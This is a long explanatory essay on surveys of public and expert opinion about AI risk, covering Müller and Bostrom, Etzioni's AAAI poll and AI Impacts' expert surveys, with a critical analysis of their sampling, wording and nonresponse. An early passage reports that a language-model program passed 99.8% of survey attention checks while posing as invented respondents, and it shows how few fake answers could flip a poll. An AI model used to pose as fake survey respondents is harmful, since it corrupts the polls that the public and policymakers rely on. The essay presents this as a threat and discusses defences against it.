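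The institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer, used to identify people who aren't reading. AP-NORC removed 83 interviews from its July survey because the respondents had skipped at least half the questions, finished in under a third of the typical time, or given the same answer to every item within each grid of questions.

These checks work much less well against AI. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that used a language model to answer surveys as an invented person. In a 2025 paper, Westwood reported that it passed 99.8% of attention checks. It cost about five cents per survey, far less than panel members are typically paid. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.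 Models have improved a lot since then.

In a study by Simone Zhang and colleagues, about a third of participants recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. This differs from fraud because the respondents are real and may agree with what the chatbot wrote, but it probably makes their answers more alike.

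A few fake respondents can flip a poll of a close election. If 510 of 1,000 respondents back one candidate, adding 20 fake respondents who back the other produces a tie. If 640 of 1,000 say that AI is developing too fast, it takes 280 fakes to bring the share down to half, and a pollster is more likely to notice that many. A saboteur, or a company with money at stake, could still distort the result of a question on which opinion is more evenly split, such as how Americans weigh regulation against competition with China.

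The best defence is to control who can join the panel. AmeriSpeak selects physical addresses and invites the people who live there, so one person can't sign up hundreds of invented members. It can't stop a genuine member from handing the survey to an AI agent, but that corrupts only one response at a time. Opt-in panels can check identity documents, limit how many surveys each person takes, and telephone a sample of respondents. These checks cost money, and the low price is the main reason to use an opt-in panel.

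### Are the opinions real?

The reason to take these polls seriously is that they agree well when the questions are similar. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast and 2% thought it was moving too slowly. In response to a similar question later that month, 22% said the pace was right and 1% said it was too slow. Including AP-NORC and Pew Research Center, at least three organisations using two kinds of sample found clear majorities for "too fast" within eight months, and almost nobody in any of their polls wanted AI to go faster.

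Opinion has also been fairly steady since 2023. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier.

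Steady totals don't prove that individuals have steady opinions. Totals would also stay about the same if people answered at random, and Converse's respondents changed sides in both directions without moving the totals much. But random answers wouldn't explain a 14-point jump in the months after ChatGPT came out, or why the totals then stayed at the new level. At least some people must have noticed something and changed their minds.

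A stronger test would follow the same people over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys from a probability panel, conducted in February and March and in June and July, with the same core questions about AI. Its tables give the totals for each survey, but a count of the people who changed their position between them would be more useful here.

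Wording also affects some results more than others. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares two 2023 surveys of the same population. In the AIMS survey, 49% thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% preferred to slow down and 8% to speed up. Asking whether to slow down or speed up makes it hard for people who think the pace is fine to say so, and many of them seem to choose the slower option. Both surveys found that very few people wanted faster development, so that result looks reliable, but the exact size of the majority for slowing down does not.

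In the YouGov poll from late May, Democrats (71%) and Republicans (66%) were almost equally likely to say that AI was moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll from late September, the gap between the parties was 22 points. Fortune notes that President Trump had opposed slowing AI down because of China, and some Republicans may have adopted his view. The two polls used different panels and questions, which could explain part of the shift. If the shift is real, the agreement between the parties that campaigners were celebrating in June may not last.

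The AP-NORC poll is better evidence of what people will put up with than of whether AI is dangerous. The same goes for a Quinnipiac University Poll from September in which 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Some people object that the public doesn't understand AI well enough for its opinion to count, and this is a good objection to using either poll as evidence of danger. But a family living below a dam can say whether it accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flood without understanding concrete, as long as somebody tells it the odds and what the dam provides in return.

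Pollsters rarely ask people to weigh one goal against another. The AP-NORC respondents rated human control, jobs, innovation and competition with China separately, so a person could call all four extremely important. A question that asked people whether they would accept a ten-year delay in new medical treatments for a stated reduction in the risk of losing control of AI would be harder to answer, and more respondents would probably say they didn't know. But the other answers would be more useful to a government that has to make that choice.

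## Four groups of experts: Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013

NORC could draw American adults from a list of addresses, but anyone surveying AI experts has to decide who counts as one. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, surveyed four different groups. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they report that the average probability respondents gave to an existential catastrophe was 6% in one group and 24% in another.

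### Earlier polls

The earliest known poll of this kind dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They were asked whether computers would reach adult human intelligence in 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results as percentages (0, 1, 17, 19 and 25), but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this was further off than the median in almost all later surveys, although early AI researchers are famous for overconfidence. The median is rough, because anyone who expected 35 years had to choose 20 or 50.

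Michie's respondents also answered what may be the first survey question about AI taking over. About half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's article gives little information about how the poll worked or whether Michie ran it.

In 2006, people at AI@50, an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College, voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 votes, 50 were for "more than 50 years" and 50 for "never". Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel polled 21 people at an AGI conference for *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). The respondents' median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do Nobel-quality research was 2045.

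The wording probably explains some of this difference. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* mentions that the Dartmouth voters may have thought "every aspect" included consciousness. It also says that many of them were probably students, while the 2009 conference was for people trying to build general AI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes that group as highly selected for optimism about how soon general AI would arrive. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reported a median of 2050 from 35 people at their own conference in Oxford.

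### The four lists

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger sample and more than one kind of expert. They emailed people who had attended a 2011 conference Müller organised on the philosophy and theory of AI, and people at two AGI conferences that he and Bostrom hosted in Oxford in December 2012. They also contacted members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the 100 most-cited living AI authors.

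The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. They then estimated how likely it was that AI far better than every human in most professions would follow within 2 years and within 30 years. Müller and Bostrom call such AI superintelligence. Finally, respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

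| Group | Answers / invited | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 / 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 / 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 / 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 / 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
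| All answers | 170 / 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The groups nearly agreed about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, with medians within ten years of each other, but disagreed much more about what would follow. The AGI group's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was four times that of the Greek researchers and three times that of the most cited authors.

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume, when answering the catastrophe question, that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. A researcher who thought there was a 10% chance of ever building it, and a 50% chance that it would then be catastrophic, should have answered 50%, even though they put the overall risk at 5%. Slashdot's *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI* quotes an Epoch Times story that mistook the average probability of 18% for the share of experts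 who expected a catastrophe.

### How the AGI group dominated the total

Attendees of the AGI conferences made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered, because they had the highest response rate. The pooled figures therefore lean towards their views. The overall 50% date of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's median, while the other three groups' medians are eight to ten years later. The overall 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years is at least 15 points higher than each of the other three groups' medians.

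If each group counts equally, the average chance of catastrophe is

(18 + 24 + 6 + 8) / 4 = 14%

instead of 18%. Weighting the groups by how many people Müller and Bostrom invited gives 12%, because the Greek association was by far the largest. Using only the Greek researchers and the most cited authors gives 7%, and using only the conference guests gives 22%. All these figures come from the same 170 answers. (The answers came from slightly fewer than 170 people, since Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups in both.)

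None of these weightings is correct, because there is no known figure for the share of AI experts who are philosophers. The group averages are more informative than any pooled average. Müller and Bostrom published them, but their abstract gives only pooled results, including a chance of "about one in three" that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. The most cited authors put that chance at 21%.

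Other writers used only one of the groups. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) used the most cited authors and called them "AI scientists". The label is defensible, since it fits them better than it fits a conference of philosophers, but the group was small, with 29 respondents.

Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the pooled medians. This hardly matters for the 50% date, where only seven people ticked it, but 28 did so for the 90% date. The median of 2075 for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence therefore covers only respondents who named a year. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any named year would make the median later.

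### Whether the AGI group should count

The AGI group's answers arguably deserve less weight, because people who think general AI is centuries away rarely attend a conference on building it. The survey was later criticized on Slate Star Codex, the blog where Scott Alexander had listed worried researchers in 2015, for oversampling "weird futurist conferences". The group also had unusual technical views. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors included copying a whole human brain in software.

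Most of the AGI group did technical work, though, and had presumably thought about general AI more than researchers who spent their careers on image recognition or scheduling. As with the AI safety leaders, their interest in the subject could have made them better informed or more biased. Researchers in later surveys have predicted earlier dates, so the AGI group may turn out to have been closest on timing, even though critics found it the easiest to dismiss.

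Later evidence suggests that the AGI group's view of catastrophe was unusual among researchers. In a much larger survey in 2023, AI authors answered almost the same five-outcome question, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives their mean for "extremely bad" as 9%. This is close to the Greek researchers' 6% and the most cited authors' 8%, and far below the AGI group's 24%. The median in 2023 was 5%, so the typical member of the Greek and most cited groups may also have given less than the group's mean.

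In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, tested whether researchers outside the AGI field would expect slower progress. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition and asked for the same three dates. The median 50% date was 2061 among 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. Readers who reached the survey through a news article about a poker-playing program gave a median of 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's pooled result.

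The AGI group can't explain the whole gap, because Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors gave 2050, which is still 11 years earlier than Walsh's AI authors. The response format may have mattered, since Walsh's respondents chose from a few dates between 2025 and 2100, or "after 2100" or "never", while Müller and Bostrom's could pick any year up to 5000. Walsh had also just asked his respondents to judge whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, which may have reminded them how many things people do at work. Non-response could also have contributed, but Walsh doesn't report how many AI authors declined to answer.

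### The people who didn't answer

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought high-level machine intelligence unlikely, or a confused idea, would ignore the survey. In the invitation, they asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they considered the exercise futile or misguided. But they also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's next book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and sceptics could guess from the title that the book took the idea seriously.

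Müller and Bostrom also tried to find out what non-respondents thought. They picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two from the most-cited group gave an average 50% date of 2025, 25 years earlier than their group's median. The one from the philosophy conference gave a date several decades later than that group's median (the paper's figures imply either 2083 or 2103). Müller and Bostrom concluded that they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, though they acknowledged that the sample was very small.

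Three answers can't rule out even a large bias. Suppose that 70% of non-respondents expected high-level machine intelligence later than their group's median. The chance that at least two out of three people drawn at random would nevertheless expect it earlier is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 22%

so Müller and Bostrom could easily have got their result even if the worry was justified. The three weren't a random draw from the non-respondents either. They were the ones who gave in, and the 25 who still refused may have had stronger objections.

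The check also covered only dates. If the 71 of the 100 most cited authors who didn't answer the original survey would have put the chance of catastrophe at 2% on average, the figure for all 100 would be under 4%, about half the published 8%. If they would have said 14% on average, the figure for all 100 would be about 12%.

One person, Hubert Dreyfus, explained why he refused. Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, was a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference. He told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI, and that merely asking such questions was biased.

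AI has since got much further than Dreyfus expected, but his complaint about the survey had some merit. He could have ticked "never" for the dates, but for the next two questions he had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and estimate what would follow, with no option to reject the assumption. Even so, answering "never" would have been more informative than refusing to take part, because his refusal left the results looking slightly more favourable to the view he opposed.

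### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Bostrom's book came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought press coverage of it exaggerated the danger and objected to the book's reliance on these surveys. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for major contributions, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), 80 of them (41%) answered. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

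Etzioni asked only when "we" would achieve superintelligence, quoting Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

*MIT Technology Review* published the results that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Etzioni combined the last two answers and wrote that for 92.5% of the fellows, superintelligence was beyond the "foreseeable horizon". But he hadn't asked them whether it was a threat, and the headline follows from their answers only if superintelligence can't be a threat when it is more than 25 years away.

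The answer "more than 25 years" covered everything from 2042 to the distant future. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one fellow who wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never." Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, reports that many would have chosen several centuries if they could. If so, the survey grouped them with people who expected superintelligence in 30 years.

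Russell chose "more than 25 years", and he was worried about superintelligence. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in the same magazine, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Bostrom himself expected superintelligence later than the surveys implied, so Etzioni's reasoning would count even Bostrom as seeing no threat. They also asked whether we should ignore catastrophic climate risks because they are more than 25 years away. Etzioni didn't really disagree about the long run. He told Carmichael that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years.

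Dafoe and Russell argued that the two surveys were entirely consistent, and they were mostly right about the dates. A typical member of the AGI group might well have chosen Etzioni's "more than 25 years" option too. The group's median estimates were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and only a 15% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years. Etzioni's options were therefore too coarse to separate the AGI enthusiasts from the mainstream researchers he wanted to contrast with them.

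The fellows may still have been more sceptical than Müller and Bostrom's respondents. A quarter of the fellows said "never", while 4% of the earlier respondents ticked "never" for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence and 16.5% for a 90% chance. The difference could be because the fellows were asked about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve, or because the earlier survey didn't include people like Dreyfus.

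Dafoe and Russell also selected their evidence. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Citing this group avoided the objection about AGI conferences, but they didn't mention that only 29 of the 100 had answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. Adding the two bad outcomes also made the result sound closer to existential risk than it was. On average, the respondents gave a 13% chance to "on balance bad", which could include mass unemployment, and 8% to existential catastrophe.

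They joked that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That would also have been misleading, because a fellow who thought superintelligence likely but not certain had to choose between a date and "never", and would presumably have chosen a date.

Both articles have had more than one headline. AI Impacts lists Etzioni's as "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which is milder but still about a question he hadn't asked. It lists the reply as "Yes, the Experts Are Worried about the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". Dafoe and Russell could say "Yes, We Are Worried" without a survey, but a claim about "the experts" needs survey evidence.

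Dafoe was also a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, though his byline gave only his post at Yale. This doesn't affect his arguments, which anyone can check against the two surveys.

In November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that his article had offered unique data on the risk of AI, but did not address the objection that he had never asked about risk. His sample was in some ways better than Müller and Bostrom's, since it came from a single, clearly defined list of senior researchers and a larger share of them replied. Asking the same 193 fellows Müller and Bostrom's question about outcomes would have done much to settle the argument. Neither side seems to have tried this, although Grace and others began asking a much larger group of researchers about both dates and outcomes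 that year.

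## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2016 onwards

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues sent a survey to 1,634 people who had published at one of two large machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. AI Impacts, the small Berkeley research group that Grace leads, repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024 as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Most of the questions have stayed the same, so readers can compare answers across years. The 2023 round led to the headlines about a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

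### How the 2023 survey worked

Müller and Bostrom chose their groups partly from conferences they had organised themselves. Grace and colleagues had less choice over whom to survey, because they invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 in any of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). Most of these researchers work on ordinary technical problems and may have no interest in general AI or its dangers.

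The publications yielded about 21,800 names. Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 1,607 didn't work. The invitation was deliberately vague, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress". The team offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another random 5%. The group offered money answered much more often, so the team then offered everyone $50, a generous amount for a survey that took a typical respondent 16 minutes. They sent at least four reminders before the survey closed on October 24.

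Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The software gave each of them a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey short and let the organisers test different wordings on similar groups. When asked about dates, half the respondents estimated the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half estimated the chance that it would happen within certain numbers of years. The question about extinction had three wordings; about half got one and a quarter got each of the other two.

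On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Critics have sometimes taken the small number of responses to particular questions as a sign that people skipped them.

To combine the dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rises over time. They then averaged the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

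The published "50% date" is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It isn't the date that the typical researcher gave.

### The results, and the missing 2024 round

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 50% date for machines beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% date for full automation of every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance of an extremely good long-run outcome (median) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
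| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Researchers' forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT was released between those last two surveys. Grace and colleagues also added four publication venues to their sample in 2023, but researchers who had published in the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

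Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though 48% of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% of respondents chose a slower pace than the current one and 39% chose a faster one. Just over half (55%) thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

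These results are now three years old. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked an online forum for more recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. They were still unpublished in March 2026. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a prediction market on whether the median would rise above 5%, and its creator extended the deadline that month to wait for the results.

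Opinion may have changed a lot since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This share isn't directly comparable with the earlier 35%, because those respondents were choosing the pace that would make them most optimistic rather than stating a policy preference. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of researcher.

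### Answers that don't fit together

The two dates in the table for 2023 contradict each other. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the 50% date for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks. In the combined forecasts, machines even outperform people at every task before they can replace a surgeon or an AI researcher.

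Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily made this mistake. But the software had split them at random, so the two groups should have given about the same dates. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differed. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date for all jobs. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may have made its dates a little earlier.

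The averaging may also stretch the gap. If a share q of respondents see practically no chance of full automation for centuries, the others must reach an average probability of

0.5 / (1 − q)

before the combined figure reaches 50%. With q at 20% that is 63%, and with q at 40% it is 83%. People's curves tend to flatten as they approach certainty, so going from 63% to 83% can take decades. A moderate rise in the number of sceptics could therefore move the published date a long way, even if most people's views hardly differed.

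The response format also had a large effect. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed periods put it 34 years away. The 2047 date combines the two groups. A writer could quote either 2040 or 2116 from this survey, depending on whether they wanted an early or a late date, although both answer roughly the same question.

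The extinction questions have a similar problem. The first wording asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes this outcome. The third added a 100-year limit to the first. The median answer was 5% for two of the wordings and 10% for the other.

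The second wording got the 10% figure, but its figure should have been no higher than the first's, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Someone could also use a fully obedient system to design a virus. A specific story seems more likely because it is easier to imagine. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters in 1982. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the US and the Soviet Union gave it a higher probability than others gave to a break in relations for any reason.

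The medians make the error look bigger than it was, though. Of the 661 people who got the second wording, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 47% of the 1,321 who got the first. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this four-percentage-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between groups of this size about one time in ten. But the second wording also had the higher median in 2022, so there is probably a small real effect. Adding a time limit lowered the share to 41%, as it logically should.

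There is a larger inconsistency in the means. Everyone also answered almost the same five-outcome question as Müller and Bostrom's respondents. The mean for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first extinction wording. The 9% should if anything have been the higher figure, because the outcome covers other disasters as well as extinction, and because respondents were told to assume that powerful AI would exist. A reader of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on LessWrong, suggested that such answers are consistent if some people think severe disempowerment would be good. A few may think so, and a few others may expect weaker AI to cause a disaster first, but neither is likely to explain most of the gap. Seeing the good outcomes listed next to the bad ones probably reminded people that AI could also go well.

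### If worried researchers answered more often

The 85% who didn't answer could affect the results more than any choice of wording. Suppose that 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, which is close to the actual figures, and call these people worried. Let p be the share of worried people among everyone invited, and suppose they were k times as likely to answer as the others. The share of worried people among the respondents, s, is then

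s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = s / [s + k(1 − s)]

If s is 40% and k is 3, p is 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.8), or 18%. If k is 1.5, p is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31%. Since the overall response rate was 15%, we can also calculate the response rates each case requires.

| How many times as likely the worried were to answer | Response rate of the worried | Response rate of the others | True share of worried researchers |
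|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 21% | 57% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 19.5% | 13% | 31% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 18% |

The median is more sensitive to nonresponse bias than the share of worried people. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If they were more than about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, the median among all the researchers invited would be below 5%.

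AI Impacts argues that k can't have been far from 1, and its first piece of evidence is that few people dropped out. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the least worried people were the ones who left or skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. So the result can't be explained by sceptics starting the survey and giving up when they saw questions about extinction. The low dropout rate is much weaker evidence about the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey. AI Impacts replies that anyone put off by the subject in advance would also have left on meeting it, which seems right for people who guessed what was coming. But someone who thinks all speculation about "the future of AI progress" is a waste of time would have deleted the email without guessing that the survey asked about extinction.

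Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who answered and 589 who didn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited. These gaps are large, but most of them hardly affect the extinction figures. Respondents in academia and industry gave the same median of 5%, and 59% of the highly cited authors gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about the same share as among everyone else. People in Asia answered a little less often than average, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median of 10%, so correcting for that would raise the result. These comparisons don't measure k directly, because public information doesn't show how worried the non-respondents were.

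The third check comes closer to the point. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them were worried and we threw every one of them out, the share of worried people among the rest would still be

(40 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) = 33%

AI safety researchers probably answered the survey at a higher rate than other researchers. A handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But there were too few of these enthusiasts to have produced the result.

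Among people who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. For those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal, it was 9%. (One table in the published paper shows a much wider difference on the five-outcome question, with 71% of the thoughtful group giving an extremely bad outcome more than 10%. Another table gives the same group a median of 5%. Both can't be right, and the first is hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave at least 10%.)

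This is AI Impacts' best evidence against self-selection. Respondents who cared less about the subject represent their colleagues better, but we learn less about AI from their estimates. The lowest answer on the scale was "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone who has never thought about whether AI might end humanity and then types 5% a few minutes into a survey probably had no opinion beforehand, like many of the people Converse interviewed in the 1950s.

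Surveys in other fields suggest that k was probably slightly above 1. In an experiment reported in 2004, Robert Groves and two colleagues offered surveys on different topics to groups such as schoolteachers and parents of newborns. The odds of taking part were about 40% higher when the topic was one the group was likely to care about. An effect of that size would mean the true share of worried researchers was 32% instead of 40%, and would bring the median close to falling below 5%. The effect should have been smaller in AI Impacts' survey because the invitation was vague and the $50 gave people with no interest in the topic a reason to answer.

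Scott Kellerman and Joan Herold reviewed surveys of doctors in 2001 and found few important differences between those who answered and those who didn't. They suggested that members of a profession are more alike than members of the public. That makes sense for questions about medical practice, but AI researchers differ enormously about the risk of extinction, so nonresponse could bias their surveys more.

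AI Impacts also defends the 15% response rate as normal for a survey of this size, citing an analysis that implies a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. It probably is normal, but that doesn't make the results more accurate. A better comparison is a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, which Grace and colleagues discuss. It went to 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 524 of them (20%) answered a very similar question about long-run outcomes. Their median for "extremely bad" was 2%. The higher response rate came with a lower median, as one would expect if worried people are more likely to answer, though differences in the year and the questionnaire could also explain it. AI Impacts' observation that the median has always been at least 5% is true only of its own surveys.

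Some people refused to take part because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had not responded. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned harm they expected from such research, among several other motives. AI Impacts says this could mean that such objections account for about 10% of non-respondents, but thinks this unlikely. Even if they did, and all of those people would have put the risk below 10%, the share of worried people would fall only from 40% to about 37%. This estimate is weak, however, because it is based on twelve volunteers.

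### Thomas Dietterich's refusal

The best-known refusal came from Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and former president of the AAAI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the point of view of people who fear an AI apocalypse. He also objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Hubert Dreyfus had made much the same complaint about Müller and Bostrom's survey a decade earlier.

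The objection to the assumption is fair for the five-outcome question, because a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible has no sensible way to answer it, and AI Impacts' software didn't let people skip it. The three extinction questions don't depend on that assumption, and a sceptic could answer 0 to any of them, yet the median answers to these questions were at least as high.

The charge of loaded framing is harder to judge. The five outcomes are balanced, with two good, two bad and one neutral, and most respondents leaned towards the good ones. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents had rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up even as an example. But asking about human extinction implies that the organisers take it seriously, and respondents who are unsure may be influenced by that. The survey also didn't ask for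 the chance that AI would prevent human extinction, for example by stopping a pandemic, and some respondents might have given that a higher number.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Both spend heavily on reducing existential risk, and AI Impacts belongs to the same community. In response to concerns about bias, AI Impacts says that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so it has little need to please anyone. It also says that much of the funding went to respondents. This was about $100,000 spent to reduce non-response bias, which would be odd if the aim were to bias the sample.

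There is no sign that anyone adjusted the results. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with code that lets anyone run their own. But the ease of raising money is less reassuring than it sounds. Money is easy to find because the funders already care about the question, and no one needs to pressure an organisation that shares their interests. If the funders influence the survey, they do so through the choice of questions, as with the AI Policy Institute's polls. For example, a foundation worried mainly about unemployment would have paid for three wordings of a question on jobs.

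### What the respondents were picturing

The survey gives human extinction as its only example of an "extremely bad" outcome, but the phrase could also cover a permanent dictatorship or a century of mass poverty. The other questions include the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is narrower but still covers outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts added it to count any outcome that amounted to the end of humanity, even if some people survived, and lists the resulting ambiguity among the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and AI Impacts has the impression that researchers tend to worry more about those than about literal extinction.

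The survey asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so it did not measure the probability that AI kills everyone. If half of a typical respondent's 5% was for disempowerment, the figure for extinction would be 2.5%, but nobody knows the actual split. Asking about the two outcomes separately would fix this. The headlines Scientific American describes nonetheless reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

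### Percentages and "1 in X"

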